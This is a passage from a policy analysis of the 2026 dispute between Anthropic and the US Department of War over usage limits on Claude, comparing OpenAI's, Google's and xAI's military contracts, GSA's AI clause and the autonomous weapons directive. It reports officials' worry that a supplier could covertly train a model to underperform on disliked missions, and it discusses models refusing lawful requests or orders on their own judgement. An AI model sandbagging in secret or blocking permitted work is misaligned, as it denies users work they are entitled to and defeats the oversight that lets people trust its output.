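Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Amodei about this in the Bloomberg Originals interview *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used the models. He also said Chang was describing "a use case that doesn't even violate our red lines", since Claude assists and a human makes the final call.

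*Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) quotes Anthropic's CEO as saying "I think" the military obeyed the principle of a human decision. A transcript of the broadcast lacks the words "I think", which makes him sound surer. Either way, he was guessing, because he did not know what role Claude played and so could not know how carefully a human checked its work. His remarks are good evidence of what Anthropic's limits allow, but not of what happened at Minab.

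Human rights groups had made this objection in a court brief in March. They argued that the weapons limit overlooks the danger to civilians from systems that only assist a human, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026). Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Manson and Chang that targeting could become so fast that human approval would be little more than a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the project that led to Maven, made the related point that officers might use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones.

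Chang also pointed out that the school had a website, and asked whether Claude should have spotted it. Amodei did not answer directly and returned to the principle that a human makes the decision. Her question raises a problem for the reliability argument, because if a model is too unreliable to pick targets alone, its mistakes also matter when it suggests targets to a busy officer. The officer therefore has to properly check the suggestions, but Anthropic's limit, as Amodei described it, sets no minimum for the time or information the officer must have.

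Amodei's defence is that Anthropic should not choose between military operations. He said he might privately think an operation was a bad idea, but the company would not withhold its technology for that reason. He believes a stronger American military deters wars. He also fears there would be far more mistakes of this kind if models made the final decision.

A wider limit, such as minimum review times or a ban on all targeting work, would address the human rights groups' concerns. But it would also give Anthropic, a private company, much more say over how the United States fights, which is what Hegseth accused it of wanting. With the narrow limit, Anthropic can say that it leaves military decisions to the military, but it does little to address most of the ways Claude could contribute to civilian deaths.

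### The constitution and the military models

In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for Claude, a document it uses in training to shape the model's values. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and says that some specialised ones "don't fully fit" it. The company told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

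Abiri calls this "an extraordinary admission". He argues that the comparison with a soldier does not apply to the version of Claude that soldiers use. In the dispute with the Department, the contract was the only restraint. He suspects that Anthropic may have no published rules for its military models.

He goes a little further than the evidence, because "wouldn't necessarily" leaves open how much of the constitution Claude Gov's training shares, and the district court found that Claude Gov has some of the commercial model's protections. There are also practical reasons for a separate version. The commercial model had already refused requests from a public health agency, and an intelligence analyst would probably get many more refusals.

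A military model that refused orders on its own moral judgement would also be hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance that Anthropic leaves military decisions to the Department. A commander can read a contract and plan around two banned uses, but cannot easily predict when a model will object. Still, the public cannot tell which values Anthropic trains into the version of Claude that helps plan military operations. Anthropic could answer much of Abiri's criticism by publishing the principles it uses for Claude Gov, without giving the model more power to refuse.

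## The case for any lawful use

The Department of War objected to letting a supplier decide whether it could use a model for mass surveillance or for weapons that fire with no human involved. It did not defend either use, and its spokesman said it had no interest in them. Under the rule Hegseth set in January, the Department may use a model for anything the law allows, and the supplier may not add limits of its own. Officials mostly defended the rule during a dispute with Anthropic, so their reasons are mixed with accusations against the company. The reasons concern who has authority over the use of force, whether a commander can wait for a supplier's decision, how much doubt a supplier's terms create, and what a supplier could do when it retrains its model.

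### Authority over the use of force

American voters choose the President and Congress, Congress passes laws that bind the armed forces, and courts enforce those laws, but nobody elects the managers of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by officials from the first Trump administration, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington appeals court. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, said that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people". He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but not that it may get its product built into military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

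This argument works even if Anthropic's two limits are wise. If every supplier may add its own rules, an army that buys from five companies has to follow five sets of rules, and each company can rewrite its set when its management changes. Someone who likes Anthropic's ban on surveillance might be appalled by a company that refused to let its model help defend a particular ally, and the any-lawful-use rule excludes both restrictions.

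The argument for any lawful use is a good reason for the Department to be free to reject Anthropic's terms, but it doesn't follow that the Department must reject them. An elected government can also agree to limits in a contract, and this one had worked under Anthropic's limits for about two years. The "any lawful use" rule came from a memorandum by Hegseth, not from Congress.

### Waiting for an answer during an operation

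An officer with minutes to act cannot negotiate with a company whose staff don't know the situation and will not be accountable for the result. Michael relied on this point in his memo of 2 March, writing that the "approval role" Anthropic had demanded would mean "significant operational risk".

The memo did not explain when or how Anthropic had demanded this. Michael did so on 24 March, in a declaration he wrote after Anthropic had sued. He meant the phone calls that, by his account, Anthropic's leaders had asked for at the meeting on 4 December. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had three months of emails and draft clauses before it and found no evidence that Anthropic sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage limits. Michael's claim therefore rests on his recollection of one meeting, written down more than three months later.

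Even if he remembers correctly, "veto" is too strong a word. The Department would have needed to call only about the two banned uses, and Anthropic could not block any use on the Department's systems. A commander who skipped the call would have broken the contract but could still have used the model.

Some of the worry is still justified, because military lawyers may well tell officers to respect a contract, which causes delays, and a supplier that learns of a breach can refuse to deliver its next model. The obvious remedy is to write the exceptions into the contract in advance, as Anthropic says its drafts did for missile defence.

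### Doubt about what the terms mean

A limit can also affect military planning even if nobody invokes it. Thayer complained that the district court gave too little weight to "operational uncertainty", and AFPI argued that a supplier able to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

Suppose a planner wants to use Claude in a system that automatically picks out incoming drones and fires at them, or in one that searches foreign communications in which many Americans appear. She has to guess whether Anthropic would call the first "lethal autonomous warfare" and the second "mass surveillance of Americans", and whether it will still interpret those terms the same way in three years. If she can't tell, she may choose a worse tool or leave out a useful function, even though Anthropic might never have objected.

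"Lawful" is not a precise word either. For example, lawyers disagree about whether an agency needs a warrant to use location records it has bought. The advantage for the Department is that its own lawyers interpret the word. They have the necessary clearances and can answer quickly, and officers can rely on what they say. Tighter definitions would reduce the uncertainty in Anthropic's terms, but some would remain as long as Anthropic had a say in what the words meant. This seems to me the most practical of the Department's arguments, and it applies to any supplier with usage limits, however reasonable those limits are.

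### Retraining

Michael also made a technical argument in his memo. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, or that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

The government changed this argument as the lawsuit went on. On 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from model updates. After Anthropic gave the court evidence that it had no real-time access to a delivered model, the government's lawyers eventually said that such access was "not DoW's true concern".

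The later version is more plausible. The supplier carries out the training that shapes a model's behaviour, and nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden flaw. A supplier that disapproved of certain missions could train its next model to perform slightly worse on them, and testers might miss it. The government's lawyers wrote that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter" a model to fit its moral and policy judgements. They produced no evidence that it had done so or planned to. The Department also tests each new model and decides when to install it.

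The same risk of tampering exists with every developer, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than other models of its kind. An any-lawful-use clause would not remove the risk, which the government's lawyers said existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Anthropic could have accepted all the Department's terms and still have been able to tamper with the next model. Testing and control over updates address the problem much more directly.

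Judges have disagreed about whether the Department's fears justified the designation. The district court called the measures "baseless", but an appeals panel ruled 2–1 in September that the Department had enough grounds to see a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

### Making models replaceable

Some academic writers share the Department's worry about dependence but propose a different solution. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state should be able to replace any model it relies on. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over six things:

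- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model handles which task
- which version of a model runs, and when it changes
- what the system refuses to do
- what it records
- who approves the final action

A supplier can weaken that control without meaning harm. It might build restrictions into its model, update the model on its own schedule, or keep the model's workings private. Even the possibility that it will withdraw gives it bargaining power. Staff who use the product may also get used to its limits and stop asking for anything else.

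Wei and Shu propose putting state-owned software between AI models and the people who act on their answers. Each model returns its analysis in a common format. The software checks it against the state's rules and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers, and an authorised officer decides whether to act. The system logs which model and version it used. Because the rules and records are kept outside the model, the state can replace the model without rebuilding the whole system. They also want the state to have the right to stay on an existing version or return to an older one. They would judge a purchase by whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

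The paper contains no experiment, and it promotes its authors' own proprietary framework. Swapping models is probably harder than its design implies, because models have different strengths and users adapt their work to them. Still, the Department would probably have failed the paper's test in February 2026, since Hegseth's order to drop Claude allowed up to six months to move to another supplier.

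If the Department had passed the test, it would have had less need for Hegseth's rule, because it could have left Anthropic's limits in place and given the excluded work to another model. Wei and Shu also say that a model's output must never directly trigger the use of force. This is close to Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, but the state would impose it on itself.

Open-weight models are another option. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, points out that a government holding a copy of the weights can keep using the model whatever the supplier later decides. He overstates how capable these models are when he says they match the best closed ones. He also notes that most of the leading open reasoning models come from China, which makes them an awkward choice for the US military. For the most demanding work, then, the Department still depends on a few American companies,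 and its best protection is to contract with several of them.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that "lawful" means whatever the executive branch's lawyers decide, often in secret, as with the bulk collection of phone records. The Department's defenders can reply that a company is poorly placed to fix this. Anthropic cannot see the classified legal opinions or the prompts, whereas congressional committees, inspectors general and courts have at least some power to demand them. But those bodies can take years to act, and a ban in a contract adds a restriction that officials cannot reinterpret on their own.

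An official exceeded the law in the dispute itself. Hegseth's post of 27 February forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed him to do this. Anthropic could sue within days because the order was public, but people whose records an agency analyses in secret usually don't know they have a reason to sue.

Another objection is that the law lags behind the technology. Amodei told Michael that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A defender of the Department could answer that Congress sometimes leaves a gap on purpose, and that a company that fills the gap makes law without a vote and should lobby Congress instead. This is a fair point about who should write general rules, but Anthropic's terms bind only those who buy Claude.

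Critics also ask why the Department would not agree to give up uses it says it has no interest in. The Department can reasonably answer that a promise not to conduct "mass surveillance" would give Anthropic a say in what counts as mass surveillance. The Department might then face disputes over programmes it considers ordinary intelligence work.

Finally, ordinary suppliers also limit the use of their products. Software licences restrict copying, and manufacturers specify the loads and speeds their equipment can bear. The district court saw nothing sinister in a technology supplier that "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The Department could reply that ordinary suppliers' terms protect the seller's property or describe what the product can safely do, and do not rule out lawful missions. That reply works against Anthropic's surveillance limit but less well against its weapons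 limit, which rests mainly on Claude's unreliability and so resembles a manufacturer's load limit.

### The clause for federal purchasing

Hegseth's memorandum covers only his department. GSA, the federal purchasing agency, proposed similar wording on 6 March, a week after the President ordered agencies to stop using Claude. GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is dated February, so GSA had probably started work on it before the break with Anthropic.

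The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and the clause took precedence over any conflicting usage policy. However, it did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer would apparently have had to drop its usage bans and switch off filters that enforced them, but could have kept the refusals it had trained into the model. GSA did not make clear what would happen when a trained refusal reflected a discretionary policy, as many do.

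The draft also addressed retraining. It required suppliers to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days to evaluate a major new version before it replaced the old one, and 15 days for a minor one. Suppliers also had to report certain changes that weakened safety guardrails within seven days of identifying them. Yet the draft forbade many of the refusals that guardrails produce. An agency and a supplier could agree to revise the licence for a particular order, so a willing agency could have accepted Anthropic's limits.

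The draft made government contractors responsible for their AI providers' compliance. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have been responsible for its provider's compliance even though it uses the provider's model under standard online terms it cannot negotiate.

Contractors objected to much of GSA's proposed clause. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) asked GSA to exempt incidental uses of AI, such as tools built into common software, and to change a ban on foreign components. Industry also criticised the unlimited licence and GSA's plan to adopt the clause without formal rulemaking, according to Jenner & Block. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause.

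The redraft of 17 June dropped the licence to use models for any lawful purpose. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it limited the government to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, and to the model's commercially available features. Under those terms, an agency that bought a model to answer letters from the public could not simply use it for criminal investigations. But an agency could still write a very broad purpose into its contract, so the change moved the argument over permitted uses to individual purchases.

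The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence in its August comments (PSC, 2026). By then the main complaints, from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, were about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles", a set of requirements on truthfulness and political neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

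GSA issued the clause at the end of September, after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. It used a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the official start date was 19 October, but that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts. GSA removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles". Suppliers must still report changes that materially weaken safety guardrails, and the government may suspend use of a model at any time.

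According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the issued clause also overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service. Whether a developer's usage ban survives will therefore depend on the wording of the clause and the individual contract, and a developer that wants to keep a ban would be wise to negotiate it before signing. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that some contractors were relieved by the clause but still worried about how it would work in practice. GSA has promised another round of public comment when it begins formal rulemaking, but by early October it had not set a date for that.

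## The case for accepting lawful use and keeping technical control

On 27 February 2026, the day the government cut Anthropic off, OpenAI accepted the term Anthropic had refused, which lets the Department of War use a supplier's model for every lawful purpose. OpenAI said it had kept the same two red lines as Anthropic and added a third. It reasons that a supplier can accept this term and still control the computers and filters that each request passes through.

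Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, defended this approach in a LinkedIn post quoted in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026). According to Mulligan, the Department was happy for OpenAI to "refuse whatever requests you want" and objected only to a company using its usage policy to govern military operations. She added that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway". If she is right, Anthropic lost its military business over usage restrictions that it could have replaced with technical controls.

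### The agreement as published

OpenAI published extracts from the contract on 28 February and added to them on 2 March. The company's three red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behaviour. It says the contract has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

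The first safeguard is that the model runs only in the cloud. OpenAI will not install it on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone or missile, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board.

OpenAI also runs the safety stack around the model, which should let it check for itself whether anyone is crossing a red line. It can update the classifiers, and it says it will not supply a model without safety training or with its guardrails off. OpenAI also wrote that other developers had "reduced or removed" their guardrails for national security customers. If it meant Anthropic, that was at best half true. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (Zvi, 2026), a blog post that draws partly on private sources, reports that Claude Gov had trained refusals, classifiers that could block or flag requests, and Anthropic engineers who could monitor queries. Their monitoring may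 have been limited, since Anthropic gave the court evidence that it had no real-time access to a delivered model.

OpenAI's cleared staff are the third safeguard. A contract document dated 27 February describes engineers who will help government employees set up and use the system, and who may work in "warfighting support settings", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). These engineers may notice misuse, but their main job is to make the system useful to the military. OpenAI says safety researchers will also be involved. The document's "System Oversight" section might explain their role, but the government blacked out all of it.

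Finally, OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Department breaks its terms. This right is little help against a use that OpenAI dislikes but the contract allows. To use it, OpenAI would also have to discover the breach and then end its contract with a customer that had just blacklisted another supplier.

### Flat and conditional bans

Anthropic wanted a ban on lethal autonomous warfare that would apply whatever the law allowed. OpenAI's published clause on weapons is narrower than its public red line, which sounds as absolute as Anthropic's ban. The clause bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause on other high-stakes decisions has the same condition, so it covers only decisions that already need a human's approval.

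Very little law requires human control of weapons. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no statute prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main rule is the Department's own Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and the government calls it a "flexible term" that can vary with the weapon and the type of warfare, according to *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security law expert.

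Suppose the Department wants armed drones to patrol a strait in wartime. The drones send video by satellite to a model in a classified data centre. An officer sets the patrol area, a six-hour window and the type of target, such as fast attack boats. The model finds the boats and directs the drones to fire without further human approval. The system has passed the tests the directive requires, and the Department's reviewers have decided that the officer's choices amount to an appropriate level of human judgment.

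Anthropic's ban would rule this out whatever the reviewers decided, because the model selects and attacks targets with no human involved. OpenAI's clause would apparently allow it, because no law or policy requires a person to approve each shot.

OpenAI answers that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon. But as Astral Codex Ten points out, a model can steer a drone remotely just as a human pilot can, so the model in this example never has to leave the cloud. The cloud restriction still has some value, because a cloud-only model cannot run a weapon once an enemy jams the satellite link. Armies particularly want autonomous weapons for places where communications fail. For the drones over the strait, where the link still works, OpenAI would have to rely on its filters.

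A flat ban on autonomous weapons also has problems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that the term has no agreed meaning, so the Department could argue that the officer who chose the area and type of target had already made the decision to attack. A flat ban can also cover systems that most people accept, such as a ship's missile defences, so it needs exceptions.

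The two kinds of ban also differ in how a rule change would affect them. OpenAI says its contract refers to today's laws and policies, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published wording gives this little support, because the directive's date, 25 January 2023, appears only in the sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control mentions law, regulation and policy without a date. If the Department rewrote the directive to require less human control, the ban would probably become narrower too. The expert consulted by Astral Codex Ten was very sceptical that the limits would stay the same. However, Brianna Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that although the directive is internal policy and not statute, updating such directives usually involves a long process.

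In September, an OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement includes a ban on directing autonomous weapons, without mentioning any condition. He may have been summarising the clause loosely, or the two sides may have changed it. In July, Warren had asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February.

### The amendment on surveillance

The first version of the contract did not ban domestic surveillance outright. It required intelligence work to comply with the Constitution, the surveillance statutes and Executive Order 12333, which governs US intelligence agencies. It also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for constrained monitoring. Glover reports that Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told The Verge that such wording was "not a complete prohibition". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research,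 an AI safety group, wrote that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years had come with a legal memo approving it.

After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The amendment of 2 March bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It adds that the Department "understands" this to rule out deliberately tracking or monitoring them, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

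On paper, the new wording is stricter than existing law, which lets agencies buy and analyse such data. It may also be stricter than what the Department had offered Anthropic. Zvi reports that in the last days of those talks, the Department would compromise on much else but insisted on being allowed to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. If that is correct, either the Department gave OpenAI on Monday a restriction it had refused Anthropic on Friday, or it thinks the new wording restricts less than it appears to.

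In a post quoted by Zvi, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, described how an "evil" Department lawyer could read the amendment's terms narrowly to get round the clause. The lawyer would argue that "surveillance" has the technical meaning it has in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the amendment cites. There it means intercepting communications, so analysing location records that the agency has already bought would not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" would be harder to get round, but the lawyer could say that both imply following someone over time, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York would not count as either.

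The evil lawyer's argument is weak because the amendment expressly mentions the use of commercially acquired data, and that phrase would have almost no effect if analysing such data never counted as surveillance. A court would probably be reluctant to read the clause that way, but the Department's own lawyers would interpret it first, quite possibly in secret. Carson himself thought that the amendment, applied in good faith, would be a real improvement.

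OpenAI also says the Department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. That should exclude the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has bought Americans' location data. However, the two clauses OpenAI published do not contain this exclusion, so outsiders cannot tell how binding it is or whether it covers intelligence staff within ordinary military commands. Rosen points out that OpenAI's agreement, like Anthropic's, does not protect foreigners from mass surveillance.

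### What Google and xAI accepted

Google signed its deal for classified work two months after OpenAI. *Google and Pentagon Discuss Classified AI Deal as Company Rebuilds Military Ties*, by Woo in The Information, had already reported that the two were discussing all lawful uses. Google has not published the contract, so the details below come from press reports, most of which rely on The Information.

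According to Tom's Hardware, Google amended its contract to allow "any lawful government purpose" and added that the model should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight. If the contract uses "should", it is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment, because "should" often expresses an expectation rather than a duty. The oversight condition may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the contract would allow domestic mass surveillance with human oversight.

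The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions about operations, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. 9to5Google reports that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. This is the biggest difference from OpenAI, whose whole case for accepting lawful use depends on controlling the filters itself. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal, called the deal's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reported.

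Google has also kept the ability to turn down particular military projects. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Withdrawing keeps Google's engineers off the project but does not restrict how the Department uses Gemini.

Less is known about xAI. Officials said in February that it had agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes in classified work. In July, Warren was still asking how those terms compared with the agreements with eight companies that the Department announced in May. The papers on xAI and Google that The Intercept obtained have no section on oversight, but this proves little because the government had not yet released either company's contract for classified work.

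| Developer | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Control of filters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the terms it sought) | Banned if fully autonomous and lethal | Mass surveillance banned | Not known | Court record and Anthropic's statements |
| OpenAI | Banned where law or policy requires human control | Intentional surveillance banned, including with purchased data | OpenAI, by its own account | Extracts published by OpenAI |
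| Google | "Should not", without human oversight | "Should not", possibly with the same exception | Google must help adjust them on request | Press reports |
| xAI | Not known | Not known | Not known | Officials' statements to the press |

### "Safety theater"

Amodei's leaked memo is the best-known attack on OpenAI's approach. The Decoder reported that the 1,600-word memo went to more than 2,000 employees. According to TechRadar, Amodei wrote that OpenAI cared more about "placating employees" than about preventing misuse, and he doubted that its "safety layer" would work as advertised. He also objected that "all lawful use" is a grey area for domestic surveillance.

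Amodei had just lost the business that OpenAI was taking over, and he wrote the memo within hours of the announcement, before the amendment on surveillance. Fortune reported that some people who had sympathised with Anthropic criticised the memo, and that he apologised for it. But he knew the Department's wording better than most outsiders. Zvi concludes that OpenAI's first version included much or all of the specific language Anthropic had rejected.

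OpenAI replies that several layers of protection are better than one. A working classifier can block a request even from an officer who ignores the contract. This is a good argument for having filters, but it doesn't establish how much they can catch.

It is a weaker argument for giving up contractual bans, because the filters partly depend on them. If the contract bans a use, OpenAI can defend blocking it as enforcing what the Department agreed to. Otherwise, OpenAI is enforcing its own preferences against a customer with a contractual right to all lawful uses. So when the March amendment strengthened the contract's limits on surveillance, it also made surveillance filters easier to defend. OpenAI has published no equivalent term for the drones over the strait, so a filter that stopped them would be much harder to defend.

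Outsiders cannot check how strong the filters are either. Astral Codex Ten concluded that OpenAI's red lines would hold only if its safeguards could block some lawful uses, and that the company had revealed too little to judge. When The Intercept (2026) asked for the contract's wording in March, a spokeswoman sent links to Altman's earlier statements.

### When a filter blocks a lawful request

Suppose analysts at a military command are looking for a foreign arms smuggler and ask the model to search a large set of messages that the military lawfully collected abroad, including thousands written by Americans. A classifier misclassifies the search as domestic surveillance and blocks it. This false refusal is fairly easy to fix, since an OpenAI engineer can review the request and have the filter corrected.

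A refusal is harder to defend if OpenAI understands the request, accepts that it is lawful, and still thinks it crosses a red line. The Department could say that OpenAI had promised a model for all lawful purposes and was now withholding it. Zvi reports that both sides in the Anthropic talks believed an all-lawful-use contract would legally bar a supplier from designing its filters to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests, which is why they cared so much about the wording. OpenAI could reply that the clause sets out what the Department "may" do with the system and does not promise that the system will perform every lawful task. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack, but it has not published a clause granting this.

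Two other government drafts give OpenAI's reading some support. One of them, GSA's March draft for civilian agencies, paired its licence for any lawful purpose with a separate ban on refusals based on a supplier's discretionary policies. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) read that ban as covering filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is in use. GSA apparently did not think the words "any lawful" alone ruled out refusals.

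The other draft came from the Department. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, released in a public-records lawsuit, that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the Department proposed this wording, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Department also calls the document a draft.

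There are reasons for doubt. The Intercept, which published the story, had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation within hours, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI had agreed to a version with the same number.

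If OpenAI's account is true, it helps the company, because the Department asked for fewer refusals and then dropped the request. If the clause was in force, OpenAI had less control over its model's refusals than it claimed. Either way, when Mulligan wrote that the Department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave", she left out that it had asked for this at some point.

A filter that stops the analysts mid-search is also closer than a contract clause to the "veto" that Hegseth and Michael complained about. Claude Gov had filters that could do this too, by Zvi's account, and nobody had complained that it refused requests it should have accepted. Yet the Department fought Anthropic over the contract and accepted OpenAI's safety stack. Perhaps the Department cares more about who claims the authority to decide than about who can block a request, or perhaps it expects OpenAI to loosen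 any filter that gets in the way. A commander who cannot risk a refusal also has a reason to keep Gemini available, since Google has reportedly promised to adjust its filters on request.

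## The case for limits set by law

Anthropic and OpenAI each tried to protect limits on the use of their models through a contract with the Department of War. Some civil liberties lawyers, senators and scholars want Congress to decide what the armed forces may do with AI. They think a private contract is the wrong place for such limits, whichever side writes it. Rosen, who runs a technology policy programme at Oxford, wrote that contracts are no "substitute for governance frameworks".

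### Where contracts fall short

Military AI contracts are mostly secret. On 1 May 2026 the Department announced that eight companies would supply AI for its classified networks. They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI's new parent SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. Two months later Warren, who had already asked for information in March, complained to Hegseth that the Department had told Congress almost nothing about the terms except that they allowed all "lawful operational use".

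Warren's July letter shows how much Congress did not know. She asked for the full wording of each contract, and whether any company had received terms that the Department refused Anthropic. She asked whether the Department used AI to select targets or to analyse bulk data on Americans, and how it checked AI-generated targeting information. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. Warren is a Democrat who calls the war in Iran illegal, but her complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on her politics, since neither OpenAI nor Google had published a full contract.

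A contract also binds only one supplier. Anthropic's bans no longer restricted the Department's classified work once it had moved to other models. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, points out that buying from several companies at once weakens each company's power to enforce its own policy.

The stronger party can also reopen a contract. The Department accepted Anthropic's limits when it signed their 2025 agreement, but within months it was demanding their removal. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to concede.

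Finally, a contract gives the people affected no remedy. If an agency broke OpenAI's surveillance clause, OpenAI could end the contract. The people whose records the agency had searched are not parties to the contract and would probably never find out about the search.

A statute is public and can bind all agencies, whichever models they use. It would even cover an open-weight model running on the government's own computers, where the developer cannot see how it is used. It would also tighten existing contracts without renegotiation, because a contract that allows "any lawful use" would not allow uses that Congress later bans. But Congress would have to provide a remedy, either by letting people sue or by ordering someone to investigate on their behalf.

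### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", testing and legal review. According to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*, senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before the Department develops and deploys it, unless the weapon is exempt.

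Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision of its policy on autonomous weapons, told reporters that the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also says in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) that the policy is not a ban. He adds that Congress now requires the Department to report any waiver of its safeguards for autonomous weapons, with the reasons and the duration, a requirement he calls "the bare minimum".

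The directive is also about weapons, but much military AI only advises the people who fire them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Claude's work in Iran, where it helped suggest "points of interest" to officers, presumably fell outside the directive's rules on autonomous weapons.

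The executive branch can rewrite the directive at any time. In May 2026 Michael told senators that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. On 5 June a presidential memorandum gave the Department 90 days to produce a new version and required yearly reviews of the directive. One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks to troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment.

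Such updates usually take a long time, but that offers little reassurance when the deadline is 90 days. Loosening the directive would probably also loosen OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons, which partly depends on the directive. A statute would prevent this, since a President cannot repeal one by memorandum.

### Personal data for sale

The law places even fewer limits on purchased data. The Stored Communications Act does not cover it, and the Defense Intelligence Agency interprets the *Carpenter* ruling as not covering it either. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix that buyers can combine and analyse brokers' records "all within a purely lawful framework".

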